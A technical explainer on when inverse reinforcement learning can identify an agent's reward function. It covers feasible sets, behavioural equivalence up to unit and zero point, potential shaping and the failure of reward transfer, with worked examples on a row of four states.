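# When an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Counts as Having Identified the Reward

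## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and why does behaviour leave it open?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent might be a skilled driver, a mouse in a psychologist's maze or a customer on a website. A reward function gives each situation a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. The task is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

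Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to determine utility functions from observations. They also credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that fit a given behaviour and derived three algorithms. They called the difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions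 makes the observed behaviour optimal. An algorithm that returns one reward has therefore chosen it from many, and what counts as a correct choice needs careful definition.

### The model

The usual setting is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states S = {1, …, d} and a finite set of actions A. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state is random. For each action a, the matrix P_a has entries P_a(s, s'), the probability of moving to s' after taking a in s, so every row sums to 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that comes one step later worth γ times as much.

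Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor into an environment, E = (S, A, P, γ). They define the reward separately, as a vector R with d entries, where R(s) is the reward for arriving at state s.

A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value in state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in s and follows π. The Q-value of an action a in state s is the same sum when the agent first takes a and then follows π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, and OPT(E, R) denotes the set of all optimal policies. There can be several, because two actions can tie for the highest Q-value in a state.

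Amin and Singh call a pair (E, π) an experiment, where E is an environment and π is the policy the agent follows in it. The inverse problem is to find an unknown reward R, given an experiment in which π belongs to OPT(E, R).

### The condition that a reward has to meet

Ng and Russell's theorem, in Amin and Singh's notation, is that π is optimal in E for the reward R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

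where the inequality holds in each of the d components. Here I is the identity matrix, and P_π is the transition matrix of the policy: its row for state s comes from the matrix of whichever action π names there.

The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ in the formula equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so multiplying it by R adds the immediate reward to the expected discounted rewards of all later steps. Call the resulting vector W. Its entry W(s) is the value of starting in s and following π. Multiplying W by P_a gives the expected value of the next state after action a, which determines the Q-value of a in each state. Multiplying W by P_π does the same for the action π chooses. The difference P_πW − P_aW therefore measures the loss from taking a once and then returning to π, and the theorem requires that this loss is never negative, so no such departure improves on the policy.

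Checking single departures from π is enough to tell whether it is optimal, even though an agent could depart many times. Bellman's equation sets the value of each state equal to the highest Q-value available there, and if no single departure from π gains anything, the value of π solves this equation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the problem in economics and machine learning, recall that the equation's only solution is the optimal value, so π is optimal. The solution is unique because applying the equation's right-hand side to any two candidate solutions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Conversely, if some departure did gain, a policy that adopted it would beat π.

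Some works give the reward for being in a state rather than for arriving in it. The condition is the same either way, because the reward for the current state does not depend on the action and so drops out when actions are compared. The derivation is in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The feasible set

Once E and π are known, the condition is linear in R, its only unknown. Each state-action pair contributes one inequality, which confines R to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex cone, so any weighted average of two of them also fits the behaviour, as does any positive multiple of one. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the set is still a convex cone when states and actions are continuous. Amin and Singh also require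 every entry of R to lie between a lower bound R_min and an upper bound R_max. These bounds reduce the cone to a convex polytope, a bounded solid with finitely many flat faces, which is the feasible set K(E, π).

Constant rewards always belong to this set, provided the constant is within the bounds. Suppose c is the vector with the same number c in every entry. Each row of a transition matrix sums to 1, so averaging c over next states returns c, and the discounted sum W = c/(1 − γ) is also the same in every state. Then P_πW − P_aW = 0, and the condition holds with equality for every action. This is true for any π, because every policy is optimal when the reward is the same everywhere.

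Fixing the scale of the reward does not rule out this solution. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require the reward's entries to be non-negative and sum to 1. The reward with equal entries is still a solution, and they warn that a linear-programming solver may well return it.

### Four states in a row

Suppose four states stand in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent can stay where it is or move right, and in state 4 moving right leaves it in state 4. It always moves right. Working through the condition for the action "stay" gives three inequalities:

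- in state 3, R(4) ≥ R(3);
- in state 2, (1 − γ)R(3) + γR(4) ≥ R(2);
- in state 1, (1 − γ)R(2) + γ(1 − γ)R(3) + γ²R(4) ≥ R(1).

The weights on each left-hand side add up to 1, so each line compares the current state's reward with a weighted average of the rewards further along. The more patient the agent is, the more weight state 4 has in that average.

Any reward that never decreases from left to right meets all three, whatever the discount factor. Examples are (1, 2, 3, 4), (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The reward (3, 0, 0, 4) also fits when γ = 0.9, because receiving 4 at every step in state 4 outweighs giving up 3 at every step in state 1 and receiving nothing in the two states between. It no longer fits once γ drops below about 0.87.

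The three inequalities rule out some reward functions but leave many others, including ones that describe agents with quite different concerns. With γ = 0.9, four rewards each drawn at random between 0 and 1 fit the behaviour about 21 per cent of the time. This is the favourable case, in which the observer knows the whole policy. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the agent passes through. A trajectory that starts in state 3 would reveal only that R(4) ≥ R(3).

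In a second environment, the same agent can either stay in state 3 forever or take an even gamble that sends it from there to state 1 or state 4. It can never leave any of the other states. Staying earns R(3) at every step, and the gamble earns (R(1) + R(4))/2 at every step on average. Both reward streams are discounted in the same way, so γ cancels, and staying is optimal exactly when R(3) ≥ (R(1) + R(4))/2.

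| Reward in states 1 to 4 | Fits "always move right" | Staying, per step | Gamble, per step | Optimal choice in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | yes | 3 | 2.5 | stay |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | yes | 2/3 | 1/2 | stay |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | yes | 0 | 1/2 | gamble |
| (3, 0, 0, 4) | yes, if γ = 0.9 | 0 | 3.5 | gamble |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | either |

If the true reward is (1, 2, 3, 4), the agent stays, and the observer can rule out (0, 0, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 4). The observer could not have ruled them out in the first environment, however long they watched, because agents with these rewards all behave the same way there.

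A reward now has to satisfy the inequalities from both experiments, so the new feasible set is the intersection of the two old ones. In the random draw with γ = 0.9, the share of rewards that fit falls from about 21 per cent to about 6 per cent. An extra experiment can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several imperfect demonstrators in one environment and work out exactly when a new demonstrator makes the set strictly smaller.

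How many candidate rewards an experiment rules out depends heavily on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures how much of a disk of possible reward weights remains feasible under different sampled layouts. Some layouts leave only a thin wedge and others a much larger region. The paper attributes the difference to which behaviours a layout makes distinguishable, not to the amount of feedback. Similarly, in the row of four states, a thousand more observations of the agent moving right would add no new inequality.

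Many rewards are still consistent with both experiments. The second provides no information about state 2, so (1, 1, 3, 4) fits both results, although an agent with that reward would choose differently from one with (1, 2, 3, 4) if offered a gamble involving state 2.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh separate three causes of this failure to identify the reward, and the row of states contains an example of each. First, a constant reward such as (0, 0, 0, 0) makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Second, a reward can be rescaled without changing the preferences it expresses. Subtracting 1 from every entry of (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which expresses the same preferences with a different unit and zero point. Amin and Singh use the version that runs from 0 to 1 as the standard representative. Third, the observed behaviour may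 be too uninformative to distinguish two rewards that differ in more than unit and zero point, as the first environment does not distinguish (1, 2, 3, 4) from (0, 0, 0, 1).

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from the constant reward and the choice of units *representational unidentifiability*, and the ambiguity from uninformative behaviour *experimental unidentifiability*. Further experiments can't resolve the first kind. No environment separates (1, 2, 3, 4) from (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because the two rewards have the same optimal policies everywhere. No experiment rules out (0, 0, 0, 0) either, because an agent with that reward might happen to do whatever the observer sees. The observer can reduce experimental unidentifiability by choosing better environments, and Amin and Singh show that in some settings the observer can eliminate it.

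The word "representational" suits the choice of units better than it suits the constant reward. Changing the units leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but an agent with reward (0, 0, 0, 0) is indifferent between staying and gambling, while an agent with reward (1, 2, 3, 4) is not. An observer who could see the whole set of optimal policies would be able to tell these agents apart, but an experiment shows only one policy from that set. The constant reward belongs in this group because experiments cannot exclude it, not because mistaking it for the true reward would be harmless.

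Amin and Singh give a more lifelike case of experimental unidentifiability, in a grid of squares with walls. The agent takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Only x may carry a reward, or another square y may carry a smaller one, with the agent passing through y whenever that adds no steps. Behaviour in a single maze is consistent with both explanations. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find out that y is rewarding, and then that the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. That last observation gives some information about how much y is worth relative to x, beyond which of the two is worth more.

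Earlier researchers mostly accepted the ambiguity and added a rule for choosing one reward from the feasible set. Ng and Russell, for instance, preferred a reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by a wide margin. Such a rule always selects a reward, but the data alone do not show that it is the agent's own.

### Why the reward and not just the behaviour

Someone who only needs the same behaviour in the same environment can copy the policy without recovering the reward. The reward matters when the environment changes. "Always move right" doesn't tell an agent what to do when it faces a gamble in state 3, and a badly chosen reward from the feasible set, such as (0, 0, 0, 1), is worse than no instruction because it predicts the wrong choice. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules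 change when economic policy changes, so a model of their past decisions is a poor guide to a new regime. Predicting what they will do there requires the specific reward they face, not just any reward that fits the old data.

Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and used them to predict what would happen under other rates. These predictions depend on the estimated preferences being right, which the observed behaviour alone cannot guarantee.

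The same concern appears in work on AI safety. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that must maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what that reward is. The robot will meet situations in which it has never seen the person act, so a record of past behaviour is not enough.

Amin and Singh write that an observer may want the reward as an interpretable model of the agent, as well as for transfer to new settings. A policy for a large maze is a long table of moves, while a reward can be as short as a statement that one square is worth ten times as much as five others. Ng and Russell made a similar point when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A psychologist who studies a mouse wants to know what the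 mouse values, and a reward that merely reproduces its path through one maze could seriously mislead the psychologist about that.

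## When do two reward functions count as the same?

No environment can distinguish the reward function (1, 2, 3, 4) from (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Some environment would distinguish (1, 2, 3, 4) from (1, 1, 3, 4), although the two experiments so far did not.

Amin and Singh base their definition on this contrast. They call two rewards R and R' on the same states *behaviourally equivalent*, written R ≡ R', if OPT(E, R) = OPT(E, R') in every environment E on those states, whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The class [R] consists of all rewards equivalent to R. The definition compares whole sets of optimal policies because a constant reward shares at least one optimal policy with every other reward in every environment, so requiring only one shared policy would be too weak a test.

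Two rewards on states are equivalent, written R ≡ R', exactly when R' = αR + c, where α is a positive number and c is the same number in every entry. Any two constant rewards are therefore equivalent, with α = 1.

### A shift and a rescaling change nothing

If α is positive, R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in any environment. When αR + c replaces R in Ng and Russell's test for an optimal policy, the constant c contributes zero to each inequality, as the previous section showed, and multiplying the rest by α changes no signs. A negative α would reverse the inequalities, and α = 0 would make the agent indifferent between all policies.

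Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behavior unchanged only because the agent keeps collecting rewards forever. In a game that ended when the player reached a goal, an extra point per step would give the player a reason to delay reaching it. In Amin and Singh's model, an agent that enters a state it cannot leave keeps receiving that state's reward, including the constant, so the constant gives it no reason to delay entering.

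Amin and Singh pick one representative from each class, the canonical form. For a reward that is not constant it is

can(R) = (R − min R) / (max R − min R),

and for a constant reward it is the zero vector. So can(1, 2, 3, 4) is the familiar (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and can(1, 1, 3, 4) is (0, 0, 2/3, 1). A shift cancels in the numerator and a factor α cancels in the quotient, so αR + c always has the same canonical form as R. Conversely, if two rewards have the same canonical form, each is a shifted and rescaled version of it, and therefore of the other.

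### A gamble separates everything else

The harder half of the proof is to show that two rewards with different canonical forms, C and C', are never equivalent. This requires only one environment in which their optimal policies differ. Amin and Singh construct one with two actions, each with its own distribution over next states that doesn't depend on the current state. The agent's current action therefore doesn't affect its later options, and an optimal policy takes the action with the higher expected reward on arrival, whatever the discount factor.

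Suppose first that C is the zero vector and C' is not. Let one action lead to the best state under C' and the other to the worst. Every policy is optimal for C, but only one is optimal for C'.

Suppose next that neither is constant but they disagree about which states are worst. Then some state x has, say, C(x) = 0 and C'(x) > 0. Let y be a state with C'(y) = 0, and let the agent choose between x and y. "Always go to y" is optimal under C, because no state is worse than x, but it is not optimal under C'. If they disagree about which states are best, the same construction works with a state x for which C(x) = 1 and C'(x) < 1, and a state y for which C'(y) = 1. (The printed proof has C'(x) < 0 at this point, which no canonical form can satisfy.)

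That leaves the case where C and C' agree on the worst and best states but differ on some other state. Take a worst state w, a best state b and a state s with, say, C(s) < C'(s), and choose a probability p strictly between those two values. The agent chooses between an action that leads to s for certain and a gamble that leads to b with probability p and to w otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is p under both canonical forms, so an agent with reward C always gambles and an agent with reward C' always chooses s, which completes the proof.

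This distinguishes the two reward functions that the earlier experiments could not separate. The canonical forms of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 3, 4) differ only in state 2, where they are 1/3 and 0. If the gamble leads to state 4 with probability 1/6 and to state 1 otherwise, its expected reward in the original units is 1.5. An agent with (1, 2, 3, 4) prefers state 2, where its reward is 2, while an agent with (1, 1, 3, 4) prefers the gamble, since its reward in state 2 is only 1. By adjusting the probability of reaching state 4 step by step, an experimenter can estimate the value of state 2 increasingly precisely, which is the idea behind Amin and Singh's algorithm.

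A deterministic environment can also separate the two rewards. Suppose an agent in s can either stay there forever or move to w for one step and then to b forever. If we average rewards with discounted weights, staying is worth C(s) and leaving is worth (1 − γ)·0 + γ·1 = γ. The definition allows any discount factor, so an environment with γ = p separates the two rewards as the gamble did. The inequalities for "always move right" in the row of states came from this kind of trade-off.

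### The same freedom as in utility theory

Economists know this result in another form. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the ranking obeys certain consistency axioms, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, and the ranking fixes that function up to a positive factor and an added constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, by unit and zero point. The standard way of measuring von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility also matches the proof above. The canonical reward of a state is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that state and a gamble that gives the best state with probability p and the worst state otherwise. If the reward is (1, 2, 3, 4), p is 2/3 for state 3.

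Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive expected utility maximisation from their axioms, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility also applies to complete outcomes, which for an agent that acts over time are whole trajectories. The utility of a trajectory is its return, the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the return up to unit and zero point. Whether these preferences determine the individual rewards equally well depends on which inputs the reward function may have.

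The unit of reward can be chosen freely only if nothing else in the agent's behaviour depends on it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that rescaling the reward changes the policy of an agent whose choices are partly random, so the unit is not free for such an agent.

### Known task rewards supply a unit

An observer can also determine the reward's unit by adding a reward of known size. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who has the same private reward R in every task, while each task adds a known reward T. The person acts optimally for R + T. In the paper's driving example, R includes courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, which matters on every trip and is hard to write down, and T rewards completing a parallel park, which is easy to specify.

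In this setting, two private rewards R and R' count as equivalent if R + T and R' + T have the same optimal policies for every environment and every task reward T. Amin and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when R and R' differ by a constant. Adding a constant to a reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so rewards that differ by a constant are equivalent. Conversely, suppose R − R' is not constant, and let T = −R'. The person with R' then has a total reward of zero everywhere and is indifferent between all policies. The person with R has a total reward of R − R', which is higher in some state j than in some state i. Given a choice between staying in i and moving to j for good, this person strictly prefers to move, so the sets of optimal policies differ.

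Rescaling can now be detected. In one example, the task reward is 2 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the person chooses whether to settle in state 1 or state 4.

| Private reward | Total in state 1 | Total in state 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 3 | 4 | state 4 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) | 2 | 1 | state 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | state 1 |

If a person settles in state 4, their choice therefore rules out both the rescaled reward and the constant one. No experiment without task rewards can rule out the constant reward, because a person with no private concerns would be indifferent between all options. Given a task reward, that person would pursue the task. Only the zero point remains undetermined, and Amin and colleagues fix it by setting the reward of one reference state to 0.

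All this assumes that the person gives the task reward T a weight of exactly 1. If the person instead maximised R + wT with an unknown positive weight w, doubling both R and w would not change any choice, so the scale of R would again be undetermined. When the task reward is a bonus that an experimenter pays a human subject, knowing w means knowing how much the subject values the money, which is part of what the experimenter wanted to find out.

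### Potential shaping

So far each state has had one reward, however the agent reaches it. Many later papers let the reward R(s, a, s') depend on the current state, the action and the next state. This can express more preferences, since a driver may dislike the turn itself as well as where it leads. It also adds a new way for two rewards to be equivalent.

Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called a potential, and define

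R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This change is *potential shaping*. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps the total addition is γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), which approaches −Φ(s₀) as n grows. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same, whatever the transition probabilities.

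In the row of four states with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 10 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. Moving from state 1 into state 2 now adds 9 to the reward, each step of staying there subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. For an agent that starts in state 1 and passes straight through state 2, these changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 after discounting. If the agent waits in state 2 for one step first, they add up to 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0, and if it stays forever, 9 − 9 = 0. The changes therefore don't affect the agent's behaviour, even though the table of rewards seems to describe a strong attraction to state 2.

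The cancellation depends on the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.5 facing the same extra rewards would gain 9 − 5 = 4 by passing straight through state 2, and might take a detour to do so. Amin and Singh's definition requires agreement at every discount factor, which shaping with a potential that varies between states cannot provide. Rewards that differ by such shaping therefore count as the same only when the observer treats γ as known and fixed.

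Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. They proved that adding any other term changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition probabilities. Their proof allows any transition, including jumps between distant parts of a maze. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show that this still holds when the observer knows that many transitions are impossible, as in a grid where only the wall positions are uncertain. They assume only that, wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them.

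This theorem is about which terms are safe to add to every reward, and it does not fully settle when two particular rewards are equivalent. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 100 and action b always gives 0, with γ = 0.9. Then raise the reward for a to 101 in state 1 only. Reaching state 1 can be worth at most 10 more than being elsewhere, so no optimal agent would give up 100 to get there, and a is still the only optimal action under any transitions. But the change is neither shaping nor rescaling, because shaping adds the same amount to both actions for a given move, and rescaling would widen the gap between them equally in every state. Amin and Singh's proof avoids such cases because it attaches rewards to states and can give the agent any set of actions.

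When rewards are defined on states and cannot depend on the state the agent leaves, potential shaping can also only add a constant, because the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on that state unless Φ is the same everywhere. According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), so adding 1 at γ = 0.9 corresponds to Φ = −10. The choice of zero point for Amin and Singh's rewards is therefore the only freedom that potential shaping leaves.

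If Φ has the same value k in every possible starting state, shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by k, which corresponds to a change of zero point in utility theory. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of trajectories determine the reward up to a positive factor, shaping of this restricted form, and arbitrary values on transitions that the agent can never reach. Jenner and colleagues select from each shaping class the one reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares, much as the canonical form selects one member of [R].

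### One environment only

An observer who studies a single environment with known transition probabilities must treat many more rewards as equivalent. Skalse and colleagues describe two further kinds of change to the reward.

The first is *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected immediate reward the same for every state and action. Suppose a gamble in state 3 is equally likely to lead to state 1, with reward 0, or state 4, with reward 10. Changing both rewards to 5 keeps the mean the same, so all Q-values stay the same and an agent that maximises expected reward treats the two reward functions alike. Impossible transitions can have any reward, because they have probability zero.

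An *optimality-preserving transformation* may change the Q-values as long as the best actions stay best. It replaces R by R' if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. The expectation is over the next state s'. This is Bellman's equation with Ψ as the new optimal value. To construct such an R', pick any Ψ, give each optimal action the expected reward that produces equality, and give every other action anything lower.

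For example, a commuter chooses each morning between the train, the bus and walking, and is back in the same position the next day. One reward function assigns these choices 2, 1 and 0, and another assigns them 2, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, Ψ is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 for both. Under the second function, the values compared with Ψ in the inequality are 20 for the train, 18 for the bus and 19 for walking. Only the train reaches 20 under either function, so it is the one optimal choice under both. Watching the commuter every day would never reveal whether the bus or walking ranks second.

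*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers a stricter standard, which counts two rewards as the same when they rank all policies in the same order. It proves that two rewards do so in a given environment exactly when potential shaping, positive rescaling and S'-redistribution turn one into the other. The commuter's two rewards differ by this standard, because "always take the bus" ranks above "always walk" under one and below it under the other. Skalse and colleagues argue that the whole order matters in practice because a learning algorithm often stops short of the best policy, and what it ends up doing then depends on how the reward ranks the other policies.

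| Rewards depend on | Rewards must agree on | What the observer cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| states | optimal policies in all environments | unit and zero point |
| states | optimal policies in all environments, with any known task reward added | zero point |
| transitions, γ fixed | optimal policies under all transition probabilities, for a change that is safe for any reward | unit and potential shaping |
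| transitions | order of all policies in one environment | unit, potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| transitions | optimal policies in one environment | any optimality-preserving transformation |

### Comparing what the data leave open with what a use can tolerate

Skalse and colleagues put these relations into one framework. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward and returns what the observer would see with unlimited data. The *invariance partition* of f groups together rewards that have the same value of f. Rewards in one group produce identical data, so an algorithm that fits the data perfectly may return any reward in the same group as the true one.

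A use of the reward is also a function, g, which might map a reward to the optimal policy in the environment where a robot will work. Its invariance partition groups rewards that give the same result, so confusing two rewards in the same group does not matter. The data are sufficient for the use if any two rewards that produce the same data, f(R) = f(R'), also give the same result, g(R) = g(R'). Every group of f then lies inside a group of g. We can therefore check whether an ambiguity is a problem by comparing the two partitions, without waiting for an algorithm to fail.

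For the commuter, let f be the set of best choices on an ordinary day. If g equals f, the data are trivially sufficient. If g is the best choice when the trains are on strike, the data are not sufficient, because the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) agree on f, but the commuter would take the bus under the first and walk under the second. Observing a strike day would reveal g, though a strike day alone would not reveal that the commuter prefers the train. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone when neither contains all the information in the other. Amin and Singh's use of several environments is an example.

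An experiment in Amin and Singh's sense does not quite fit the framework, because the reward does not determine which optimal policy the agent follows when there are several. "Could have produced the same behaviour" is therefore not an equivalence relation. For example, an agent that chooses between states 1 and 4 goes to state 4 if its reward is (1, 2, 3, 4) and to state 1 if its reward is (4, 3, 2, 1). A constant reward could have produced either choice, but those two rewards could not have produced the same choice as each other. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that its behaviour shows when it is indifferent. They concede that this assumption may be demanding.

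### A reward learned under one set of transitions

The framework is most useful when the environment changes between training and deployment, a case for which Skalse and colleagues prove a strongly negative result. For any true reward R and any training and deployment transitions, any expected reward can be assigned to each state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Some reward R' that differs from R only by S'-redistribution in training will have exactly those expected rewards in deployment.

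The proof needs only two linear equations for each such state and action, with the rewards for the possible next states as the unknowns. One equation fixes the average of these rewards under the training probabilities, and the other fixes it under the deployment probabilities. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The gamble in state 3 pays 0 for reaching state 1 and 10 for reaching state 4, with even odds in training, so its true expected reward is 5. A learned reward of 530 for state 1 and −520 for state 4 also averages 5. If the probability of reaching state 4 rises to 0.6 in deployment, the true expected reward rises to 6, but the learned one falls to 0.4 × 530 − 0.6 × 520 = −100. An agent with the learned reward would then avoid the gamble, even though it has become slightly better.

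Because S'-redistribution leaves all Q-values unchanged, the result covers every data source computable from Q-values, including optimal policies. It rules out a guarantee but does not show that a disaster is likely. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards is unlikely to return 530 and −520. Bounding the reward, as Amin and Singh do, also helps. If the observer knows that the two rewards lie between 0 and 10 and average 5, their average in deployment must lie between 4 and 6. The theorem relies on rewards of unlimited size, and the closer the two sets of probabilities are, the larger those rewards have to be.

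It also relies on the reward being able to differ by next state after each action. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and Skalse and colleagues note that S'-redistribution then disappears. But transfer is still not safe under that restriction. The commuter's rewards depend only on the action, and the observer still cannot predict what happens in a strike.

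Rewards for arriving in a state, as in Amin and Singh's model, have a weaker version of the problem. Suppose that, from every state, one action leads to state 1 or 4 with equal probability and the other leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each action then has the same expected reward under (0, 0, 0, 1) as under (1, 0, 0, 0), although an agent free to choose between states 1 and 4 would do opposite things under the two rewards. Amin and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, no choice of task rewards can distinguish two private rewards if their difference adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Here the difference always adds zero, because every policy visits states 1 and 4 equally often on average, so task rewards cannot distinguish these two rewards either.

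### Is the remaining ambiguity superficial?

Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability "in some ways superficial" and recommend ignoring it. The invariance partition makes this claim precise for the choice of unit and zero point. If f maps each reward function to the complete list of its optimal policy sets, one for each environment, then two reward functions fall in the same cell of f's partition exactly when they are behaviourally equivalent. The ambiguity in unit and zero point is therefore harmless for any use that depends only on this list, including any prediction of what an optimal agent with this reward alone would do.

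Two reward functions that produce the same behavior on their own can produce different behavior when another reward is added to each. Suppose an engineer learns the reward (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) from a person whose reward is (1, 2, 3, 4), then gives a robot 2 extra points for reaching state 1. The robot will go to state 1, but the person would still go to state 4 with the same bonus. Scale also matters when someone adds two people's rewards to find a fair compromise, because the choice of units determines whose wishes count for more. Amin and colleagues call the ambiguity that remains in their setting "merely representational and of no real consequence". That claim is better founded in their setting because their definition already requires agreement under every added task reward.

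Potential shaping is harmless for prediction as long as the discount factor stays the same, but it can mislead someone who reads the reward to understand the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish this purpose from imitation in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A psychologist given the shaped reward from the row of states would report that the mouse is drawn to state 2 and hates to leave it, which would be wrong even if every prediction based on that report were correct.

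## What does exact success require, and why may the output be arbitrary for a constant reward?

Amin and Singh define success at exact identification in terms of the class [R] of rewards equivalent to R. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm *succeeds at identification* if, for every non-constant reward R, it outputs a reward R̂ ≡ R after observing an agent whose true reward is R. If R is constant, any output counts as a success.

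The output must belong to [R] but need not equal R. If the true reward is (1, 2, 3, 4), the algorithm may return (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) or (−5, 0, 5, 10), but not (1, 1, 3, 4) or (0, 0, 0, 0).

"For every reward" means that the algorithm is fixed before anyone knows which agent it will face. A program that always printed (1, 2, 3, 4) would fail because it would be right about only one class. An algorithm that misidentifies even a single class also fails, however unusual the agents in that class, because the definition contains no probability distribution over rewards.

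In each environment E, the agent follows some policy in OPT(E, R), and the definition doesn't restrict which one. The algorithm must therefore also succeed whichever optimal policies the agent follows. Suppose the reward is (1, 2, 2, 4) and the agent, given a choice between states 2 and 3, goes to state 3. This choice shows only that R(3) ≥ R(2), so an algorithm that inferred R(3) > R(2) would be wrong.

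### An indifferent agent can copy any other

Without the exception for constant rewards, no algorithm could meet the definition. Suppose Ada has the reward (1, 2, 3, 4), while Ben has the reward (0, 0, 0, 0) and follows the same policy as Ada in every environment. Ben can do this because every policy is optimal for him.

An algorithm run on each of them picks the first environment before it has any data, so Ada and Ben face the same one and respond with the same policy. The choice of the second environment depends only on that response, so it is also the same for both, and so on. However many experiments the algorithm runs, it collects the same record for both and therefore gives the same output. That output is wrong about Ada if it is constant and wrong about Ben if it is not.

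Randomizing the algorithm doesn't help. If it returns a constant reward for Ada with probability q, it also does so for Ben with probability q. It is right about Ben with probability q and about Ada with probability at most 1 − q, so for at least one of them it is right with probability at most 1/2.

An agent with reward (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) can also copy Ada everywhere, but we can solve that by counting the two rewards as the same. We can't do this for Ben, because his reward can be confused with every other reward. Merging it with all of them would put every reward into a single class, and any output would then satisfy the definition.

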